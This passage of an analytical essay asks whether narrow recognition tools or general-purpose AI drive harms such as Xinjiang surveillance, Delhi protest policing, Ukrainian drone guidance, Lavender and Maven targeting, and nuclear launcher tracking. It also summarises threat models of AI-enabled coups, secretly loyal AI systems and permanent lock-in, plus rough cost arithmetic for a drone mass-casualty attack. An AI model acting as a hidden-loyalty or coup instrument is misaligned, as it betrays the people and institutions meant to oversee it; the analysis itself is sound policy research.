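Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on residents and flags some of them to officials as possible threats. For *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019), the campaign group Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app that officials use to access the platform. Since late 2016, the authorities have subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass arbitrary detention, political indoctrination and limits on movement. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that up to one million people, about one in 13, were in "political education" camps. This is severe harm by any definition that counts the loss of basic rights.

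The platform needed little intelligence to flag people. It could flag them for legal, everyday behaviour such as travel, or for their age or relatives, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. A database can apply a fixed rule to find, say, every man under 40 with a brother abroad. The platform was in use by early 2018, years before language models could have helped with such work.

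Officials still decided whom to detain. *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

It is harder to say how much the software contributed. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing in Xinjiang a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, the South China Morning Post reported. If she is right, the software's flags were partly an excuse for detaining people. A government that had already decided to detain hundreds of thousands of people could have given each village a quota, and twentieth-century governments imprisoned millions with card indexes and informers. Xinjiang therefore shows that severe repression can be carried out with narrow tools, but not that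 the tools were necessary. The software probably let the police check far more people against the same criteria, and more often, than clerks could have.

### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveillance tools help a government prevent dissent, as most writing on surveillance assumes. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also collected nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of which were between public security agencies and face recognition firms. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

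When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on averages for the whole sample, that is roughly 0.7 of an extra contract after 18 extra incidents. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the economists used only the part of the unrest they could predict from the weather.

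To find out whether the purchases worked, they could not simply compare unrest in places with more and less software, because the police buy most where they have had trouble. The weather offered a way round this. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are also protesting, and the police have no control over it. The economists asked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more face recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for each prefecture and quarter, their model was

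unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × software + *c* × (weather × software)

with each quantity measured in standard deviations from its average. They estimated *a* at about 0.92, *b* at almost zero and *c* at about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of software, a rise of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. If the prefecture's stock of software was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less.

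The weather's effect fell by more than half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not detectably reduce it. Neither did face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that places with the software were simply better run. Controlling for police hiring hardly changed the result.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The estimate for software alone was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in some versions of the calculation and only at the 10% level in others. Oddly, in average weather, a larger combined stock of software and cameras went with more unrest, perhaps because the police bought both where they expected trouble. The benefit to the police outweighed this only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual. The data also come from news reports,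 so a police force that became better at keeping protests out of the news would look as if it had prevented them. Beraja and colleagues replied that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

"AI-tocracy" concludes that AI supplies part of China's capacity for coercion, not that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The AI purchases it covers ended in 2019, so that part came from narrow tools. Repression also helped fund better tools. Within two years of its first public security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

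### Reported uses in Israel and the United States

No comparable measurements exist for other governments' systems. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Microsoft cut off some of its services to the unit the following month, after its own review supported parts of the story.

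An agency that keeps everyone's calls can go back to what a person said before anybody suspected them. This takes storage and search, which narrow tools provide. The same news organisations had reported in March 2025 that the unit was building a language model from intercepted conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about the people they were watching. The mass storage of calls was a separate capability that did not depend on the language model.

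In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Palantir software to track and round up immigrants, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026). In that piece, the journalist Jason Koebler said that surveillance contractors do things the government would need a warrant to do itself. If so, the agencies benefit as much from a gap in the law as from the software.

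The towers along the Mexican border are easier to classify because we know how they work. Anna (2026), in *The global net*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, describes at least 350 towers. More than a million people, mostly in Mexico, live within view of them. Radar detects movement, a camera zooms in, and software classifies the target as a person, an animal or a vehicle and alerts the Border Patrol. The system can follow someone from one tower's range into the next. These steps need only narrow capabilities, and a Border Patrol agent makes the arrest. The government plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 more towers, or about $670,000 each.

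Customs and Border Protection says the towers have helped agents catch significantly more people and have discouraged others from crossing. That is plausible, but the agency is judging its own programme, and the number of arrests also depends on how many people try to cross. Americans who live near a tower can't opt out of being watched, though this alone is a much smaller loss of rights than the one in Xinjiang.

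### Delhi, July and October 2026

In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of young people gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, after the authorities voided the results of a medical entrance exam because the paper had leaked. Many supported the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a satirical movement that had turned into a real one. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* that the police placed four face recognition units at the entrances and exits, where software compared faces with police records while officers watched the results. In *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, Inzamam and Kar (2026) also reported seeing a police van with eight cameras doing the same job, drones overhead, and photographers the police had hired to move through the crowd.

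The Delhi Police told India's Supreme Court that the system identified 2,873 people at the site between 20 and 26 July, all with criminal records. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* quotes their assurance that it does not build profiles of peaceful protesters. Whether that is true depends on who is in the records. *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) notes that one category is "Bad Characters" and that nobody outside the police can inspect the databases. It adds that they probably over-represent Muslims, Dalits and other groups that police have historically discriminated against. It also cites a 2019 newspaper report that the Delhi Police had compiled a dataset of "habitual protesters". Without a published error rate, outsiders also can't tell how many of the 2,873 matches were correct.

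The October operation aimed to stop a protest planned for 10 October to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. Sinha (2026), in *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India’s Preemptive Policing Crackdown*, describes how the police followed at least 200 groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram and drew up separate lists of about 500 organisers and about 100 independent reporters. Officers phoned people and visited their homes to warn them off. They also checked hotel registers, according to Hindustan Times' *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (2026). Then they arrested leaders before dawn, took activists off trains and arriving flights, and detained more than 5,000 people.

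The newsletter *The global net* says that police used face recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to the protest, citing Sinha's article. Sinha writes that cameras and face recognition at crowded points identified thousands of protesters, but the article cited for this is about the 2,873 people in July. For October, the reported details point mostly to chat groups, lists of names and hotel registers. The closest thing to an eyewitness account comes from a student who told Inzamam and Kar that he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising them from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. An officer could recognise people this way from a few photographs, without face recognition software.

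The October operation may not have needed much AI. If each of the 200 groups produced 500 messages a day and an officer could skim 1,000 an hour, 13 officers could cover a day's messages in one eight-hour shift. Most of the labour was on the streets. Sinha puts the security force at over 35,000, about seven for every person detained.

Detaining 5,000 people for part of a day does not meet the standard for severe harm used here. The police said that within a few hours they released the people they had removed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Hot, fresh, good meals’* (2026). But if the same methods stopped every large protest in India for years, more than a billion people would lose the practical ability to assemble, and the harm would be severe even if no detention lasted overnight.

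### What the tools cannot do by themselves

Surveillance has arguably achieved less than its critics feared. The NSA gained little from its bulk collection. Ball adds the example of London, where cameras are everywhere but most footage goes unwatched, even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants it checked. The Chinese results are consistent with this, since cameras reduced unrest only where the police also had software to recognise the people in the footage.

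Courts and officials can also obstruct repression. During the October protests, India's Supreme Court told the authorities to prevent illegal detentions and restore normal public services, according to Outlook India's *Protesters Detained, Journalists Held As Delhi’s Anti-CEC Stir Faces Police Crackdown* (2026). Raju, Jahnavi and colleagues found in *Over 20 journalists recount the Delhi Police’s use of brute force* (2026) that the order did little to deter officers from detaining journalists. A court can restrain the police only if they obey it, so this check also depends on the choices of many officers.

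Ball thinks past failures are no longer reassuring. He imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI-powered personas that post for months and earn enough trust to join the private groups where people organise protests. A few undercover officers could infiltrate a few groups, but infiltrating groups in hundreds of cities at once takes either a great many officers or language models, so narrow tools alone are not enough for this step of Ball's scenario.

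### Replacing the obedient official

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this argument in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, on the blog Windows on Theory. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, about 1% of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, which also had full-time staff. The same share would be 30,000 informants in a city of three million, or 3.4 million in the United States. Carlini noted that human staff occasionally refuse orders or leak. An AI bureaucracy would do neither, because it would be loyal to whoever controlled its training or instructions.

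Barak gives the example of the American tax authority. If AI did most of its work, which he thinks current models can do or nearly do, its leaders could open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Training each AI agent to behave ethically might not prevent this, because each would see only one file, with nothing to show that someone had picked the taxpayer for political reasons. A human inspector who follows the news may notice that all the targets belong to one party.

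This kind of repression requires a general-purpose model, but not what Barak calls a "Nobel laureate" level of intelligence. An AI tax inspector, for example, has to read letters, follow up inconsistencies and write a case that will withstand a challenge. Barak also cites research by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify anonymous people at scale from unstructured text, even when there is no shared email address for a database to match. The models need only modest autonomy, because each AI inspector handles a file and a person chooses the victims and the purpose.

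The argument is weaker on physical repression. Barak says that a government already has a monopoly on violence, so it needs no new machinery in the "world of atoms". That is true while the police and the army obey, but their refusal has often ended regimes. An AI clerk can't arrest anyone, and Delhi would still have needed its 35,000 personnel if a language model had drawn up the lists. A ruler can partly get round this with punishments that consist of paperwork, such as tax investigations, frozen accounts and cancelled passports, which need few police as long as most people comply.

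The Chinese data show an early stage of the change Barak describes. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. Narrow tools apparently replaced some of the officers who watch the streets but created work for people who interpret the output, and general-purpose models can now take over that work.

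### Amodei's four tools, coups and lock-in

In an essay of January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also starts from the official who might refuse. Present-day autocracies, he argues, can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and AI could remove that limit. He lists four tools that worry him most:

- fully autonomous weapons, including swarms of drones that could follow every citizen
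- surveillance that reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so
- propaganda from AI agents that get to know people over years and shape their opinions
- strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which would also coordinate the other three.

A narrow version of this surveillance already exists, since people's calls and routes through a city can be searched. Amodei describes a much stronger version, which breaks into almost any computer and infers opinions that people have kept to themselves. His whole essay assumes "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Barak and Amodei therefore describe similar dangers at very different levels of capability. Barak asks what it takes to replace clerks,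 while Amodei asks what it takes to make a government that nobody inside or outside the country can remove. Amodei's answer may be right, but it doesn't show what the tools of 2026 can do.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group has always needed many other people to seize a state, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this need. They describe three routes. A head of state could staff the government and army with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to obey the law. A few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems that surpass human experts in strategy, cyberattack and weapons design. The first route resembles Barak's AI bureaucracy but includes the army, and the other two require AI well beyond the level of a tax inspector.

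Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), consider how long such rule could last. Dictatorships usually change because rulers die, their successors want different things, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their original purpose. They think artificial general intelligence would remove these causes. A regime could store many copies of an exact description of its aims, compare them to correct errors, and assign those aims to AI systems that would not age or stop pursuing them. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if no outside power overthrew it. This conclusion depends on AI that can run a state, and they don't claim that less capable AI would be enough.

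### Two harms, two answers

The test gives different results for severe repression and for permanent rule by a few people. The two have many steps in common, so evidence for the first is easily mistaken for evidence for the second.

| What the rulers need to do | Severe repression | Permanent rule by a few |
|---|---|---|
| Find opponents | Narrow tools and informers | Narrow tools, plus general-purpose models to judge loyalty |
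| Decide whom to punish | Officials, or fixed rules if mistakes don't matter | AI officials that follow the rulers' orders |
| Arrest and guard people | Police and soldiers | Machines, or very few people under constant watch |
| Keep their own servants loyal | Pay, fear and purges | Loyalty that comes from training |
| Outlast themselves | Not necessary | AI that keeps the same aims and adapts the means |

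Narrow tools are enough for severe repression if the government has plenty of people to work with them. Xinjiang's platform had no general-purpose model, and people set the aims, did the planning and served as guards. A government with fewer reliable officials, such as a junta that has just seized power, could achieve only less severe repression with the same software, because it could not follow up most of the flags. Barak's AI clerks would matter a great deal to that government, but they would mainly save money for a state with a large security service.

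Permanent rule needs AI with general agency, because narrow tools leave a ruler dependent on other people. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, into a third generation, with hardly any help from AI, but it has depended throughout on heirs who wanted to continue, officers who chose not to overthrow the family and a powerful neighbour. Narrow tools can make such dependence safer, since a ruler can track his generals as easily as his students. But the person who runs the tracking system then becomes the one to fear, and any official assigned to watch that person poses the same problem. To avoid having to trust anyone in particular, rulers would need systems that can run the security service and respond to new threats, as well as a replacement for the people who carry the guns.

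## Which military harms run on small recognition models?

The AI in weapons that steer themselves to a target is mostly small and specialised. Armed forces use recognition models, which pick out objects or patterns in pictures, sounds or records, to guide drones and to suggest targets for officers to approve. They could also use these models to search for an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. People decide to fight in each case, but how much the killing depends on the model varies widely.

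### Drones that keep going when the radio fails

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry explosives and which a pilot steers into the target by watching live video. Jammers can block their radio link with noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A pilot attacking that equipment therefore loses control just before impact.

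Guidance software takes over before that happens. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, an attack goes as follows:

1. The pilot enters a code and flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise control can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
2. The pilot searches the video for a target, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen.
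3. The pilot confirms the target and locks on to it.
4. Software on the drone tracks the target and steers towards it, even if it is moving at up to 80 km/h.
5. The drone hits the target with or without a radio link. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly.

Systems like this can lock on from about one kilometre away in combat and two kilometres in good conditions, so the pilot can stop steering well before the drone reaches the jammer. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

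The model has to run on the drone, since a model anywhere else would need the link that the jammer has cut. Barak wrote on Windows on Theory, in a discussion of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, that he thought a large model in the cloud had never been a realistic way to direct a killer drone, because the main attraction of an autonomous drone is that it can evade jamming. Delay is a problem too. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds between pilot and drone, during which a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

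Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. A module from one of these companies, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 including the camera. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves.

### How much does the guidance help?

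Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV drone missions typically succeed 10% to 15% of the time, and that very good pilots reach 30% to 50%. With autonomous guidance, the rate is around 70% to 80%. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to about 80%, which fits the CSIS figures if the starting point is a skilled pilot. Guidance would then roughly double a good pilot's success rate and multiply a typical pilot's by at least five. It also cuts training to a day or less. CSIS says units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

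Many of these numbers come from soldiers and from manufacturers with products to sell. A hit means only that the drone struck reasonably close to the aiming point, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

It is harder to say how many drones have such guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By 2025 it was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. NORDA Dynamics, one of several Ukrainian suppliers, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026, enough for about 1.1% of a year's production at that rate. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 the technology spread to the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.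 Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these a year. Varenikova (2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptors also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, the long-range kind that Russia sends against cities, between November 2025 and June 2026.

Ukraine also counters jamming without AI, using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to carry video and commands instead of a radio signal. These drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*.

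According to Kirichenko, drones of all kinds cause 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties. In September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put their share of strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). These mass deaths would continue without any general-purpose model. Most would also continue without small recognition models, because human pilots caused heavy losses before the models were common, and cables can replace the models at shorter ranges. Recognition models mainly increase the number of hits an army gets from its drones and its less skilled pilots.

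### Who picks the target?

With VGI-9, a person chooses the target. Russia's Tyuvik drones work similarly, striking by themselves after an operator has picked the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025). In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy", which covers tracking, navigation and the final approach.

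On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the debris showed that the drone had selected the target itself, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

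A drone can select a target in this sense with only a detector and a fixed rule. The detector gives each object in the picture a label and a score, and the rule sends the drone at the highest-scoring object whose label is on a permitted list. ZIR, another Ukrainian system in the CSIS study, recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Its makers trained it on openly available data and are combining it with a free autopilot program, so that a drone could search a zone and attack what it finds without radio contact.

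A small recognition model on a drone can't tell whether a man beside a petrol pump is a soldier. An army that cares whether he is needs a person, or a much better model, to decide whether to attack him, but an army that doesn't care can use the small model as it is. The drone doesn't need general agency in either case, because an officer has chosen the zone, the time and the kinds of target.

### Could one person launch thousands?

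In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film about palm-sized drones that find people by face recognition and kill them with a small explosive charge. Activists showed it at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. According to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, Russell has suggested that a single person could use such machines to kill many thousands, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. The argument is that someone has to aim every rifle and fly every piloted drone, but if weapons find their own victims, the number of deaths depends on how many weapons an attacker can obtain and release.

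Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film science fiction in an article that his think tank, CNAS (2017), republished in part. He agreed that the technology existed, and thought that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He objected to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work (he pointed out that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film), that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks.

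Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied point by point. They mainly argued that because such weapons need no individual supervision, a small group could launch as many as it could get. In his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected armed groups to mount larger and more autonomous drone attacks, citing an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. But he still doubted that such groups would reach the scale of mass destruction. The two sides largely agreed about the machines but disagreed about what governments and terrorists would do with them.

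Events since then have supported each side on different points. Governments now make small lethal drones by the million, though for use against armies. Jamming was one of the main defences, but onboard guidance defeats much of it. Nets still work, and both armies in Ukraine hang them over supply roads, but they can't cover every crowd. Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better. Even with a state's money and expertise, Ukraine's security service needed about a year and a half to prepare its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with 117 smuggled drones.

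Suppose, as a rough estimate, that three-quarters of the drones hit, each hit kills one person, and an armed drone costs $500. Killing just over 50 people, enough to count as catastrophic under the American state laws, would take about 70 drones and $35,000. Killing 2,000 would take nearly 2,700 drones and over $1.3 million, as well as 2,700 explosive charges and a launch site that the police wouldn't notice. A determined group might manage the smaller attack. The recognition software would be among the easiest things to obtain for the larger one, so whether it succeeds depends more on controls on explosives and bulk purchases than on progress in AI.

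### Lavender

States can get weapons easily, but deciding whom to bomb can slow a large bombing campaign. Software can speed up that decision without controlling any aircraft. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reported for the magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects.

The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data that included social media connections, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of those characteristics they shared. People with high scores became possible targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. Its training examples included some civil defence workers, which would tend to raise the scores of other rescue workers.

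These details come from unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify them. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) reports that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military said that Lavender's output was only advisory and that people made the important decisions.

The officers put the system's accuracy at 90%, which probably means that about one in ten people listed was not a militant, or some 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. If the software had instead wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, it would have listed over 200,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, several times the reported total.

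Human review might have caught many of these mistakes, but one officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check would catch women the software had picked out, but it would miss a male rescue worker or a militant's male cousin. At that speed, ten officers could review the entire list in under three working days. The army would need about 1,800 officers to spend an hour on each name and finish in the same time.

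Two other systems reportedly did related jobs. Habsora suggested buildings to target, and Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a listed man had gone home, often to his family, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Scoring people, scoring buildings and checking whether someone is at a given address are all narrow tasks, and none requires a language model. People chose the score threshold, how carefully to check the scores, and how many of a man's relatives and neighbours they would kill along with him.

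If the reports are right, narrow tools were enough for an army with plenty of bombs and loose rules to do severe harm. As in Xinjiang, this doesn't show that the tools were necessary, since air forces killed civilians on a huge scale long before they had computers. But officers who had to build each case by hand would probably have taken far longer to name 37,000 people.

### Maven in the Iran war

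The United States used a general-purpose model as well as recognition software in its 2026 war with Iran, so it is harder to isolate what the recognition software contributed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that the White House counted over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

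Maven combines radar, satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer vision models draw a box around each possible target. A user selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude until the company's dispute with the Pentagon, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

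Maven's exact role in Iran is known only from press reports. The *Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed that advanced AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, RTÉ reported.

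An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. If so, targeting would still be ten times faster without the language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that Claude was available on classified networks, so most of that saving probably came from computer vision and from putting everything on one screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the new element in Iran was the scale and pace of the bombing, since AI had been part of targeting for years.

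On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare describes AI's role in the strike as unclear. He cites a preliminary military assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

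The two explanations could both be true. A person may have failed to update the map, and a fast system may then have carried the mistake through to a strike before anyone questioned it. In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it. Even if only one target in 1,000 were wrong, a list of 13,000 would contain 13 mistakes.

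Slower checking would have required few people by the US military's standards. Spending two hours on each of 340 targets a day would occupy about 85 people working eight-hour shifts. Some mobile targets would leave during the review, but buildings would still be there. The time available for review therefore depended largely on how fast commanders wanted to bomb.

Recognition models and ordinary software would have been enough for a campaign that killed thousands. The general-purpose model probably made the campaign faster and may have let fewer analysts handle more targets, but there is no public evidence that the strikes depended on the model.

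### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear state that can find a school on a map can also look for missiles on lorries, which might do far more damage than any bombing campaign. Since the Cold War, nuclear powers have relied on the threat of a second strike, meaning retaliation after a nuclear attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States and the Soviet Union each had to expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked first. That threat works only if some of the victim's weapons survive the first attack, so countries put missiles on submarines and on vehicles that keep moving.

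Better detection could weaken the threat of retaliation. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. A recognition model can scan them all and flag only those that might show a launcher. If a government believed it could find and destroy every enemy weapon, it might be tempted to strike first. If its rival believed the same, the rival might fire early to avoid losing its missiles.

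The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. In later work they argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making hidden forces easier to destroy. The warning was renewed 17 years after it first appeared, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. After holding workshops with experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation concluded in 2018 that AI could upset the nuclear balance by helping to track mobile launchers. They thought it might do so even if it didn't work very well, as long as the other side believed it did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also treats beliefs about technical progress as a separate influence on how much risk governments will take.

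Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that attackers will be able to find enough of an enemy's retaliatory forces to escape retaliation. They discussed their *Foreign Affairs* article on the subject in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. They accept that a state that could escape retaliation would have unrivalled power to threaten others. But an attacker has to find almost all of those forces at nearly the same moment, while the defender can respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and quieter submarines.

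The arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A matcher that finds 95% of launchers would be excellent by the standards of face recognition on a London street, but it would still leave the defender about five missiles to fire back. Assuming that each launcher is found or missed independently of the others favors the defender, though. If all the launchers share a habit that gives them away, such as always returning to the same kind of shelter, an attacker who spots it might find them all.

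False alarms are a further problem for the attacker. If the search area also holds 20,000 lorries of a similar shape and the model wrongly flags one in 100, it will flag about 200 lorries along with 95 real launchers. Two-thirds of the warheads would then fall on lorries, unless other sensors could tell them from launchers. Decoys would add more false targets, and they cost much less than missiles.

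Even if a model recognises a mobile launcher, the launcher can move before a missile reaches it. At 60 km/h, it can travel 30 kilometres in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker would need to watch it continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

Submarines are even harder to find because light and radar barely penetrate seawater. Navies listen for them, and a narrow model can help pick out an engine from background noise. Ukraine's Zvook network does something similar for aircraft. Its microphone stations cost about $500 each and detect drones nearly five kilometres away, and software identifies the type of aircraft from its sound. Missile submarines are harder to hear than drones because engineers design them to be quiet. If too little of a submarine's sound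 reaches the microphone, a better model won't help, and the attacker needs more or better sensors in the water.

The case for hiding depends on the hider keeping up with the seeker's technology. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change the balance between them. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that past experience is a good guide. A country that is years behind might not know which of its habits a rival's software could recognise, and so which to change. The danger would then be greatest for smaller nuclear powers with few launchers and old submarines.

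Narrow tools can improve the tracking of nuclear forces enough to frighten a rival into building more warheads, or into preparing to launch on a warning that may be false. Either would raise the risk of nuclear war, though nobody can measure by how much. A first strike that prevents retaliation would require near-perfect detection, sensors that can follow every launcher and submarine, and weapons that arrive in time. More general AI might help plan such an attack or design the sensors, but someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in orbit and under the sea, where the other side could see at least some of the preparations.

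## Do chemical and biological design tools need general AI to be dangerous?

A chemical or biological weapon has to be made as well as designed, and so far AI helps much more with the design. Drug companies and universities have narrow tools that propose new molecules, while general-purpose models can explain laboratory work to people with no experience of it. Which kind of tool helps an attacker more depends on what the attacker already knows.

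### What a design tool does

A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as genetic sequences, to predict or design molecules such as proteins. Some do a single job. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's shape. Others do many jobs within biology.

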